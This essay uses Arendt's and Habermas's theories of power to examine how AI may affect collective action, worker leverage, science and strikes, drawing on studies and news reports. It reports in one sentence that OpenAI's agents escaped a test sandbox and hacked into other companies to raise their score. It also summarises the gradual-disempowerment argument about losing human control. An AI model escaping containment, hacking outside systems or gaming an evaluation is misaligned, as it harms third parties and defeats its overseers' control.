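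The dispute is about what people must share before they can act together. Habermas wrote that communication in Arendt's sense aims at agreement and forms a common will. On Canovan's reading, Arendt never expected a plurality of people to end up with one will; a public world with common institutions holds them together while they go on disagreeing. Kenney adds that they need only specific, limited agreements about what to do.

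The one-hour general strike in Czechoslovakia in August 1968 fits this reading. The strikers presumably included convinced communists who wanted Dubček's reforms and others who wanted no communism at all. They could strike together without agreeing about socialism, as long as they stopped work at the same hour and trusted that others would too.

Canovan and Kenney seem to be right about this, but Habermas had good reason to emphasize talk so heavily. Arendt wrote that people form opinions only through open discussion, and the strikers could not have agreed on an hour without communicating. But he was wrong to expect the talk to end in a shared conviction, because a shared undertaking is enough.

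### Communicative power in *Between Facts and Norms*

Habermas returned to Arendt in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main book on law and democracy. Verovsek counts thirty mentions of her name in it, compared with two in the two volumes of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, published eleven years earlier. Habermas now divided power into several kinds, as Flynn explains in *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy*. Communicative power arises when citizens reach agreement through public argument. Administrative power is what officials use to carry out the law. Social power is the ability of privileged interests to get their way. For Habermas, law converts communicative power into administrative power, and the state's use of its power is legitimate only if that power comes from communicative power and social power does not interfere.

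The process starts when one citizen makes a claim and another accepts it for reasons, although she was free to reject it. This gives both of them some motive to act on it. Habermas admitted that the motive is weak, but when many citizens do this, their agreements add up to something that officials should not ignore. If people in a steel town argue for a year about the smoke and come to want limits, the council may pass a law, and inspectors can then fine the mills with power that comes from the argument. A mill owner who gets the law weakened by threatening to close has used social power to interfere with this process.

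Habermas held that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a lawful process of debate. Their reasons may be moral, practical or about who they want to be as a community, and he allowed bargaining between interests if the procedure is fair. His account covers much of what Arendt's vocabulary leaves out about strikes.

But Flynn found the book ambiguous about who has communicative power. In some passages it arises wherever citizens argue about politics. In others, citizens outside parliament can gain only "influence", which becomes power when elected bodies legislate. On this narrower reading, the people who kept the underground radio stations going in Czechoslovakia had influence but no power, a conclusion Arendt would surely have rejected. Flynn prefers the wider reading. Barreyro goes further and argues that citizens can generate communicative power independently of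 the political system and even against it. She can cite Habermas's remark that his theory contains an "anarchistic core".

Plot objects to a different part of the theory, the picture of public opinion laying siege to the political system without trying to conquer it. He argues that parties shape opinion and compete for temporary majorities rather than just waiting inside the system for arguments to arrive, and that this is how democracies settle conflicts that argument leaves open. Verovsek thinks Habermas himself moved in this direction, since in his later political writings he treats a majority vote as a provisional stop in a continuing discussion.

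### Power over other people

Lukes makes the realists' simpler complaint that definitions like Arendt's and Parsons's hide the fact that people exercise power over others, often against their interests. Weber's definition centers on this fact. For example, a tenant knows that a landlord who can evict her next month has power over her.

Presbey (1992), in *Hannah Arendt on Power, Consent, and Coercion*, defends Arendt, much as Arndt does, by arguing that power over others depends on what some group can do together. She argues that repressive governments that succeed usually have the support of some such group, perhaps a minority of the population, the army or a foreign superpower. Likewise, the landlord can evict his tenant only because courts and police cooperate in upholding his property rights.

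This explains well where domination comes from, but it does not show that we should reserve the word "power" for the source. The tenant wants to know who can do what to whom. In the 2005 second edition of his book, Lukes also conceded that power is a capacity and that power over others is only one form of it. Much of the remaining quarrel is about which of two real things, domination or its source, should be called power.

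### Violence at the founding

Realists also doubt that power and violence are as separate as Arendt made them. Menge (2019), in *Violence and the materiality of power*, observes that current debates about power mostly leave out political violence. The founding of states is a hard case for Arendt because she hoped to find power there in nearly pure form. She noted in *On Revolution* that the stories of Cain killing Abel and Romulus killing Remus place violence at the beginning of politics. Her counterexample was the American colonies, in particular the Mayflower Compact of 1620, in which settlers promised one another to live under laws they would make themselves.

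But the colonists and their descendants extended these communities over land they took from Native Americans, who had no part in the promise. Arendt herself called slavery the primordial crime on which American society rested. Her account of the Greek city has the same problem, since its citizens were free to act together partly because they used violence on slaves at home.

Arendt could answer, as in the case of Kádár's Hungary, that violence only removed obstacles to power, since many conquerors have founded nothing that lasted. But this answer has the same difficulty as before, because it still makes violence a condition of some of the power she admired.

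In *Violence and Power* (2007), the political theorist Keith Breen agreed with Arendt that realists such as Weber reduce politics to domination. But he thought she defeated them by redefining politics as a kind of friendship that excludes violence, which he found just as one-sided. He wanted an account in which cooperation and hostility both belong to politics, rather than a return to Weber.

### Domination inside the group

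People who act together may still be unequal. Presbey accepts that power means acting in concert, but she doubts that a powerful group has to be diverse or democratic. Her example is Malcolm X during his years in the Nation of Islam. He considered himself merely the mouthpiece of its leader, Elijah Muhammad, but his enthusiasm and hard work still made the organization more powerful. A government that wins consent through lies can be powerful too, though it risks losing that power when people find out.

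Arendt distinguished followers, who know that their leader depends on them and that they can recall him, from subjects, who feel they can only obey. Presbey thinks she was right that people who help decide what their group does are more fulfilled. That does not mean their group can do more, because a member who has argued through every compromise in a plan may be less enthusiastic about it than one who never asked about the compromises.

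The philosopher Amy Allen tried to keep both senses of power. In *The Power of Feminist Theory* (1999), she argued that feminists need to describe how men dominate women, how women act despite this domination, and how they act together to end it. She called these power-over, power-to and power-with, and treated all three as forms of a general capacity to act. She took much of her account of power-with from Arendt. In a 2002 article, she compared Arendt with the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how power shapes people's conduct and their sense of who they are. Both thinkers rejected the command view of power, and Allen thought each could supply something the other lacked.

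Her terms help describe a union in which the men plan the strike and the women cook for the picket line. The union has power-with, while the men in it also have power over the women. The strike might fail if the women stopped cooking. Arendt might have objected that calling both things "power" invites the confusion she was trying to end. The risk is real but seems manageable if people say which kind they mean.

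### When machines replace cooperation

These disagreements lead to different judgments about AI. Imagine farmers along a canal who used to meet every month to divide the water. An AI system run by the canal company now sets the schedule, and every farmer gets more water than before.

For Arendt, the farmers' power disappears if they no longer meet or count on one another, even with the extra water. The company has not taken it from them, because power in her sense is not something anyone can take.

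A realist would say that power has changed hands. The farmers used to decide about the water, and now the company does, or whoever can change the system's settings. The farmers will notice this when they cannot stop the company from favoring its largest customers. Arendt's answer and the realist's are compatible. The farmers may have lost the ability to act together while the company gained control over them, and the company's control may be secure mainly because the farmers have stopped meeting.

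Habermas would want to know how the farmers came to accept the schedule. If they argued out the rules for sharing water, understand how the system applies them and can reopen the argument, he would have little reason to object to a machine doing the arithmetic. If the system instead sends each farmer whatever message is most likely to make him drop his complaint, the company is acting strategically, even if every farmer ends up content. This test is hard to apply from outside, because a farmer may simply say yes in either case.

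## Can every individual become more capable while the group loses power?

The farmers on the canal ended up with more water and less say in how to share it, although nobody had forbidden them to meet. Arendt writes in *The Human Condition* that whoever isolates himself "forfeits power and becomes impotent", no matter how strong he is or how good his reasons are. She makes no exception for people who withdraw because they no longer need anyone, so her claim covers the farmers too.

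Part of this is true by definition, because power in Arendt's sense exists only between people, so a person who acts with nobody cannot have it. Her view of the consequences could be false. She believed that losing power destroys political communities, often after a decline that few people notice, and that even the greatest wealth cannot make up for the loss. She says history is full of examples but gives none in that passage.

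### Skilled subjects of a kind tyrant

Arendt pointed out that many tyrants have been benevolent, although people usually fear tyranny for its cruelty. She thought the old fear of tyranny was partly a fear that it condemns both ruler and subjects to futility. The craftsmen who flourish under a benevolent tyrant are her clearest case of people who are individually capable but collectively powerless. A potter left in peace may become better at his craft every year. But if the ruler doubles the tax on clay, the potter's skill won't help him, and he has nobody to object with.

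In Arendt's account, fear and suspicion keep the tyrant's subjects apart. An AI system that makes each potter self-sufficient could keep people apart without frightening anyone. William Dixon, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power is Lost* (2013), reads Arendt as allowing that public spaces can shrink either through brutal repression or through a "gentle decline" into technocratic administration.

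But the gentle version may last longer. Arendt thought that a tyranny starts to destroy itself as soon as it exists, because it cannot generate enough power to sustain itself. That is some comfort if the tyrant depends on officials who no longer trust one another, but less if machines do their work. She also conceded in *On Violence* that completely impotent regimes have sometimes survived for long periods because nobody happened to test them.

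*On Violence* also suggests why people might accept such a bargain. Arendt describes a landlord who wants a high profit and a tenant who wants a low rent. Both would benefit from a building fit to live in, but the rent is due now and the building takes years to deteriorate. By then the landlord may have sold it, the tenant may have moved, or either may have died. Similarly, a good AI assistant saves its user an evening this week, while the residents' association whose meetings she no longer attends may take ten years to collapse.

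### An owner and a hundred workers

An invented example shows how everyone can gain while a group loses its leverage over someone. An owner has a workshop and a hundred workers. Each worker produces 10 units a day in the workshop, for a total of 1,000, but only 1 unit a day on her own. The owner produces nothing alone, so if all the workers leave, he gets nothing.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is one measure of how much each person matters to the total. It is the average amount that a person's arrival adds to output, taken over every order in which the 101 people could arrive. A worker who arrives after the owner adds 10, and one who arrives before him adds 1. Each happens in half of the orders, so a worker's value is (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5. On average, 50 workers arrive before the owner, and he raises the output of each from 1 to 10, so his value is 50 × 9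 = 450. The workers' combined 550 and the owner's 450 add up to the total output of 1,000.

The Shapley value is a standard of fair division, not a forecast of wages, but suppose the workers and the owner do divide the output this way. If one worker quits, she and the owner each lose 4.5, which is most of her income but one percent of his. If all hundred quit, he loses all his income, while each of them still has 1.

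Now the owner gets an AI system and can produce 1,000 units alone. The workers have AI too, and each can produce 6 alone. If working together no longer adds anything, each person's value is what they can produce alone. Every worker has gained half a unit, yet the owner would lose nothing if they all walked out.

The workers have also gained some independence. A worker who quarreled with the owner used to risk falling from 5.5 to 1, and he can no longer threaten her with that. If pay were all they disagreed about, she might reasonably call this an improvement. But suppose the owner starts draining waste into the river that supplies the town. A hundred workers could once have told him to stop or lose his output. Now they can ask, vote or sue, but each of these works only if he has to take it into account.

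The AI system may still need people to run it. Suppose it works only if ten technicians all turn up, and that they are newcomers who produce nothing elsewhere. Whichever of the eleven people, the owner or a technician, arrives last then adds the whole 1,000. Each is last equally often, so each has a value of 1,000 / 11, or about 91. Ten people now have leverage, where a hundred did before, and any one of the ten can stop production alone.

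The owner has a strong motive to change this. If he trains twenty technicians, any ten of whom can run the system, his value rises to about 524 and each technician's falls to about 24. Eleven technicians then have to act together to stop production.

| Situation | Owner's value | Each worker's value | Each technician's value | Who can stop the owner's production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 450 | 5.5 | none employed | All 100 workers together |
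| AI that runs itself | 1,000 | 6 | none employed | Nobody |
| AI that needs ten particular technicians | about 91 | 6 | about 91 | Any one technician |
| AI that needs any ten of twenty technicians | about 524 | 6 | about 24 | Any eleven technicians together |

The example assumes that workers keep their incomes after their work stops mattering to the owner. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarizes a 2025 paper by the economist Restrepo that reaches a similar result in a formal model. In the model, AI can do all the work that growth depends on. Total wages never fall below their earlier level, but labor's share of national income shrinks toward zero as computing power grows.

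*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that humans "will indeed be missed", because people will still have to direct the machines, check their work and accept liability for it. This would put at least some of them in the technicians' position. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that, in the nearer future, further automation would raise average wages but reduce labor's share, though workers in some sectors could lose. Labor's share in the United States had already fallen from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. In the invented example, the workers' share of total output falls from 55 to 37.5 percent.

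### Leverage without power, and power without leverage

Before AI, the workers' leverage was the 450 the owner stood to lose. This is not power in Arendt's sense, because an indispensable technician can have leverage alone, while power requires people to act together. The figures would be the same if the workers had never spoken to one another. They would also be the same if all hundred joined a union that bargained as a single person, since the union's value would be 550, or 5.5 per member. The Shapley value here measures how much the owner depends on the workers, regardless of whether they could ever agree to walk out, which would require power.

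After AI, the hundred can still have power, even without leverage. Arendt thought the only material condition power requires is that people live close together, and the hundred still live in the same town. They can meet, found a school, or test the river water and publish the results. But she also thought that institutions decay once people stop upholding them, and the workshop no longer depends on these people.

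There is a good case that Arendt would not have counted this as a loss of power. She admired the Athenian statesman Pericles for his confidence that the meaning of a deed does not depend on victory or defeat. People who stand up to the owner together and fail have acted in concert as fully as people who succeed. She treated the Czechoslovaks' resistance in 1968 as a textbook case of power even though they were defeated.

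Arendt's confidence that power can change anything, however, depends partly on people having leverage over their ruler. In *The Human Condition*, she calls nonviolent revolt one of the most effective ways of acting ever devised, because a ruler can answer it only with mass slaughter and is then "cheated of his prize, since nobody can rule over dead men". This argument assumes that the ruler wants people to rule. An owner whose machines produce 1,000 without anybody's help loses nothing he wants when the workers stop cooperating, so he has no reason to make concessions.

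Arendt's remarks on bureaucracy support the same conclusion. Western students in the 1960s could gather and speak freely, yet she described everyone under a bureaucracy as deprived of "the power to act".

Arendt would probably have said that the workers keep their power on the day the machines arrive but are likely to lose it later. She thought power disappears when people do not exercise it, and people who find that their meetings change nothing have less reason to attend the next one. This prediction about behavior could be wrong, since some persecuted churches have held together for generations with hardly any leverage over anyone.

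### Assistants that serve one person

None of the hundred workers in the invented example loses income when AI arrives. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how helping one person can harm another. They simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid, with the assistant learning to help only the user. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, with walls and movable boxes in their way. Each time one of them reaches a goal, that person scores a point and gets a new goal.

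In this research, "empowerment" is a technical term for the mutual information between an agent's next few actions (three in these simulations) and the state of the grid afterwards. It is high if different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, and zero if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does.

The researchers generated 400 random layouts, a hundred for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and work toward it. Depending on the assistant and the objective, the bystander had less empowerment than under a randomly behaving assistant in 27 to 96 percent of layouts. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 27 percent when it maximized the user's empowerment and 96 percent when it pursued the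 user's goal. The researchers suspect that in the latter case it treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to stop them.

Sometimes the assistant did harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box in place because the user's goals never appeared there. The choice of baseline matters in such cases because an assistant that moves boxes at random will presumably free a trapped bystander sometimes.

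Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user's own assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user scored significantly less.

The grid measures something closer to strength than to power, because each agent has it separately. The simulated people cannot talk, change their habits or combine against the assistant, so they have no power to lose. But a group might be affected as in one of the paper's everyday examples, where a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms and the rest of the team find it harder to coordinate their own work. If everyone on the team had such an assistant, each person would gain from their own and be a bystander to all the others. Each simulation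 has only one assistant, so the results don't show whether people would gain more than they lost.

### More productive scientists, narrower science

Science is a more revealing case because scientists have to rely on one another's work. Near the end of *The Human Condition*, Arendt noted the irony that scientists, supposedly the least political of people, were almost the only ones who still knew how to act in concert.

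*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

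Together, however, the AI papers covered a range of topics 4.63 percent narrower than other papers did. Papers that cited the same earlier work also cited one another 22 percent less often when that work used AI. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers around popular topics who take little notice of each other's results. Teams that used AI also had 1.33 fewer people on average, and junior scientists accounted for about two thirds of the difference.

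This is the closest evidence so far to individual gain and collective loss, but citations are a weak measure of acting together, because two chemists can cite each other for years without working on anything together. The smaller teams may be better evidence, because team members have to count on one another. The study could not fully establish that AI caused these differences, and it mostly covers methods older than today's chatbots.

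AI can also broaden the range of what scientists study. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied the effects of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. They found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding that AI work gathers where data are plentiful, because AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none.

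### What users feel and what their chats show

Many people who use AI every day say it gives them more control over their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in the spring of 2025. The researchers worked for Google and a firm called Gemic. Participants reported a greater sense of personal agency more often than any other experience. One woman in Singapore credited AI with her higher pay and with the respect her male colleagues had begun showing her. Another said the time it saved let her take two-hour lunches with her colleagues.

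Participants less often felt better able to deal with institutions, and those who did mostly meant that they could find their own way through them. A parent of an autistic child, for instance, felt better able to judge whether clinicians knew their job. Participants who felt more personal agency rarely felt that they had any influence over society. "I can't stop it," a German participant said of AI's effects on society. We would expect this combination from Arendt's account, but a study of 51 heavy users cannot show how common it is, and the participants may have felt just as powerless about society before they used AI.

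In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to seriously distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher when people asked about relationships or lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average.

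Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only individuals, because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. In one of their examples, someone wants to protect a forest from a development project but is short of time, so she has an AI draft her public comment. By their definition, she is disempowered if the comment misstates her view, but not if it is accurate. The five hundred residents who object to a road through their neighborhood could each file an accurate letter this way without ever meeting. None of them would count as disempowered, and a researcher reading their transcripts one at a time could not tell that the residents' association had stopped meeting.

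## Does AI that takes over joint work remove a source of collective power?

Most adults need other people most regularly at their jobs. Arendt did not think that people who labor side by side are acting together, so on her account, colleagues do not necessarily lose an occasion for acting in concert if AI does the work they used to do together.

### Labor and the labor movement

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt describes the laborer as alone with his body, "facing the naked necessity to keep himself alive". Laborers usually work alongside others because most jobs need many hands, but she thought this company hid how lonely the activity is. A gang of laborers falls into a common rhythm until each may feel that he is one with the rest. This eases the work, much as marching in step eases walking for soldiers, but the laborers lose their individuality. She called this merging of many into one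 "basically antipolitical". She contrasted it with Aristotle's view that a community consists not of two physicians but of a physician and a farmer, who are different and have something to exchange.

If Arendt is right, a machine that replaces a labor gang takes no power from its members, because laboring never gave them any. Yet she also wrote that the European working class, through its political action from the revolutions of 1848 to the Hungarian revolution of 1956, produced "one of the most glorious and probably the most promising" chapters of recent history.

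Arendt resolved the apparent contradiction by separating the labor movement from the activity of labor. Workers stood out because they entered public life before society had found a place for them. In the French Revolution they had their own costume, the long trousers that gave the sans-culottes their name. She also repeats a story from Seneca that the Roman senate considered making slaves dress alike but dropped the idea because the slaves would then recognize one another and notice their potential power. She considered what the early movement's members did for a living "incidental", and the movement attracted people from other classes too. She distinguished it from the trade unions, which "have gone from victory to victory" on pay and security, while workers who wanted a new form of government based on councils lost every time. By 1958 she thought the movement's political role was almost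 over in the richest countries, because workers there had become jobholders like everybody else and their organizations had become ordinary pressure groups.

This separates the movement from the work too sharply. Many of the Hungarian councils she admired began in factories, where people already knew whom they could rely on, and after the Soviet tanks arrived the councils relied mainly on strikes. Even if Arendt was right that labor is not action and contains no power itself, it brought the same people to the same place every day and gave them leverage because they could withhold it. AI could take away both the meeting place and the leverage.

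Arendt's remarks on automation do not consider what would happen to people who could no longer threaten to stop work. She feared "a society of laborers without labor" because she thought people would not know what to do with their freedom. She saw no group left that could teach them, since even presidents and kings thought of their offices as jobs.

### One person with AI, or two people without it

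Much of the work that AI now takes over joins people who know different things, so it is closer to the dealings between Aristotle's physician and farmer than to gang labor. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment on such work at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Between May and July 2024, employees spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers analyzed the results of 791 employees, whom they had randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot. The chatbot was built on GPT-4, which other models have long since surpassed. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, working together over a video link. Experts graded the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how each had been produced.

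| Who worked on the proposal | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above people alone without AI | Share in the top tenth | Rise in positive emotions, in standard deviations above people alone without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% | 0.27 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% | 0.46 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% | 0.64 |

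One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. If the grades follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations puts an average proposal ahead of about 64 percent of those by people working alone without AI. Once people had AI, a partner added almost nothing to average quality. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

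The reason for the result matters more here than its size. Without AI, technical staff working alone proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI that difference largely disappeared. The company had been pairing people so that each could supply what the other lacked, and its executives complained that it was hard to find a time when both could meet. AI gave each of them separately what the other would have supplied, as though the physician no longer had to go to the farmer.

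Pairs without AI did better only at choosing among their ideas. Every person or pair first wrote down five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for individuals and pairs who used AI. The researchers suspect that the chatbot was too agreeable, whereas a colleague raises objections. Judging proposals with someone who disagrees is also closer to what Arendt valued than writing them is.

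The experiment measured proposals and moods, which leaves out most of what matters about power. It paired people at random for one day, so it can't show what happens to colleagues who have relied on each other for years. If the chemist and the marketing manager stop meeting because neither needs the other's knowledge, they probably won't miss the meetings much, judging by how participants felt that day. But they will be slower to discover that they both object to the same decision by their superiors.

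### Being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of worry from colleagues to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. If AI replaces people in them, citizens and consumers lose both kinds of influence. AI will also be better than people at pursuing whatever harmful goals a system already rewards. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law, until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. All of this could happen without any AI seeking power or any government planning it.

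States have needed people's labor, taxes and military service. Rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. In "rentier" states, which live largely on oil or similar revenue, rulers depend less on taxpayers and can act more independently of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Companies have also depended on people, who could strike or refuse to work for them. Unions lose leverage if the employer can use AI instead, and an industry that decent people avoid could replace them with machines.

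Arendt would recognize the idea that rulers depend on the ruled, but she described this as dependence on their support, which involves consent. Kulveit and colleagues rest more of their argument on people's usefulness, which has often given people little protection. Slave owners depended heavily on their slaves' labor, but this did not make them serve the slaves' interests. Arendt's explanation was that the masters were organized. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse together, which requires power in her sense. This strengthens the case for concern, because AI might end employers' need for workers and also empty the places where workers learned to refuse together.

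Institutions that arose partly because governments depended on people's work can outlast that dependence, at least for a good while. Governments look after pensioners, whose labor they no longer need, though pensioners vote and most workers hope to become pensioners. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one for the half century since. But oil did not replace Norwegians' labor, and their government still needs nurses and teachers. I would not put much weight on either case as a forecast.

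In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that they would all lose control. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and distribute the revenue. Davidson grants that this would concentrate wealth severely, since few people own much capital. But he thinks the few dozen people who head leading states and AI companies could agree to avoid competing in ways that would make them lose control. He finds the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing only in versions that require misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people did not intend, or that end with a small elite in charge.

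For Arendt's question, it makes little difference whether a few dozen people keep control or nobody does, because nearly everyone else has lost their leverage either way. Unlike wage earners, people who receive dividends or state payments have nothing to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that pays its citizens out of AI profits gains economic leverage over them. Davidson also suggests using AI to help deal with the problems as they appear, which is sensible for people who can still influence their government.

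Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios portray people as onlookers. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and hardly any that slows the process, although new machines have repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to create both opponents and a bloc of loyalists whose livelihoods depend on it. He notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize.

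He is probably right that people will resist, and his objection fits Arendt's view that people can unexpectedly begin something new. But he concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

### Strikes about AI and strikes against it

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 shows what workers can win while an employer still needs them. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the writers wanted studios to limit generative AI to tasks such as helping with research. They struck for nearly five months, and the contract that ended the strike barred studios from treating AI as a writer. The writers bargained over the technology before studios could use chatbots to make shows without them. Such contracts run for a few years, so writers will need to be able to strike again to keep the protection.

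Nurses in New York have already found that they need to defend the AI protections they won in writing. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a tentative deal to end their monthlong strike included a 12 percent raise and safeguards on AI. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) reports that by December, a dozen nurses at Montefiore Hospital had learned that a contract with Datavant, a company known for its heavy use of AI, was replacing their jobs. Their union says this violates the protections it won. Few jobs are involved, but the case will test whether the nurses can still make the hospital honor its agreement without another monthlong strike.

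Employers have also used AI during strikes. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, describes how striking journalists at *The Guardian* noticed headlines that seemed to belong on a prop newspaper in a TV drama and realized that managers had generated them with AI. Weeks earlier, the head of the AI company Perplexity had offered his services to *The New York Times* during a strike by its technical staff. He later said he had meant technical support on a busy day, not replacements for anyone. People's World reported that the union at the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* filed a grievance in early 2024 over what its president called an attempt to replace its members' labor with AI. The owner had also hired more than two dozen human strikebreakers, according to Common Dreams' *'AI Will Not Scab Us'*.

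In these cases AI did small jobs, and did them badly, so we can learn little from the strikes about what current models could do. The strikes do point to a difference between machines and human strikebreakers. Pickets can't win over a chatbot, but they can argue with a person, shame him or persuade him to join them, and some people refuse to cross a picket line in the first place.

A proposal on OnLabor would have American labor authorities presume retaliation whenever an employer permanently automates strikers' work during a strike over pay or conditions. The employer could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that better technology had made automation cheaper than hiring permanent replacements. That defense may be rare today, but improvements in AI make it easier to prove, so the rule would protect strikers less as the threat of automation grew.

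### Jobs that disappear without a dispute

AI may shrink a workforce without giving the remaining workers an event to strike over. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) reports that a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University says the university's use of AI is reducing staff without mass layoffs, which the union calls "passive automation". Presumably, the university doesn't fill some posts when people leave. If so, there is no dismissed colleague for the others to rally around, but fewer workers are left to join the next strike. The union has an interest in the matter, and its account of one employer doesn't establish how common the pattern is or how much of it AI has caused.

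Other workers have gained from the growth of AI. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, report that the building trades unions are benefiting from the data center boom while other unions look for protection from AI. An electrician whom three data center builders want to hire has more leverage than before. But unions have a harder time acting in concert when some of their members depend on construction that others want to slow.

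### The people who build AI

Few workers have shown as much leverage as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the board had gone. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company would have been worth very little without its researchers. Microsoft had also offered the employees jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave. Workers can use such leverage for any purpose, and in this case they used it to strengthen the person at the top.

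In July 2026, employees of rival companies signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories included senior executives.

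This was a request, whereas the OpenAI letter had been a threat. The signers' main obstacle was competition between companies rather than their own employers, since Anthropic's chief executive signed too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each has reason to fear being the only one that does. A walkout at one company would therefore mostly help its competitors. A walkout at all of them would avoid this problem, but it would require the signers to trust people they compete with.

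Staff at Google and OpenAI had tried to build that trust in a different letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", about limits on military uses of AI. They accused the US government of playing the companies off against each other, and wrote, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Montesquieu's tyrant, as Arendt describes him, also relies on people not knowing what others think. Each signer of a letter can see who else might join in later, although signing forces nobody to act.

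The July letter was about automated AI development, which could also make its signers dispensable. Hong's finding that no leading model met one research group's standard for its own employees suggests that the companies still need them. If AI did most of the research, however, 700 people could leave and the work might continue. Only the few who run the computers or approve the results would still have leverage, at least until the company trained enough substitutes, as the workshop owner did with his technicians. Researchers who want a say in how their companies use AI are better placed to demand it now than they will be later.

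Arendt found an old version of this ambition in Plato. She wrote that someone who starts an enterprise can remain its sole master only if the others merely carry out orders and no longer have to join "of their own accord, with their own motives and aims." In 2023, OpenAI's board found that its employees had motives of their own. AI agents that replace employees are not reliably obedient either. A week before the July letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score, Axios reported. The agents' disobedience gave no employee a say in the company's decisions.

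## Does automated enforcement free rulers from needing people's support?

A ruler's soldiers might have motives of their own, which is the same difficulty Plato's master had with his helpers. Arendt thought this protected subjects better than any shortage of weapons. During the Spanish Civil War, the Austrian writer Franz Borkenau had concluded that modern armaments left revolutions little chance. Arendt replied in *On Violence* that technical improvements "make hardly any difference", because governments have always been far ahead in weapons and have always needed people willing to fire them. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers.

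Arendt mentions a small case from Berkeley in 1969, when police and National Guardsmen used bayonets and riot gas against unarmed students in the dispute over People's Park. Some Guardsmen openly fraternized with the students, and one threw down his arms and shouted that he couldn't stand it any more. He was sent to a psychiatrist, who diagnosed him with "suppressed aggressions". Arendt thought the diagnosis absurd. One such refusal doesn't leave a government without force, but the government can't know how many others will refuse.

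### The exception for robot soldiers

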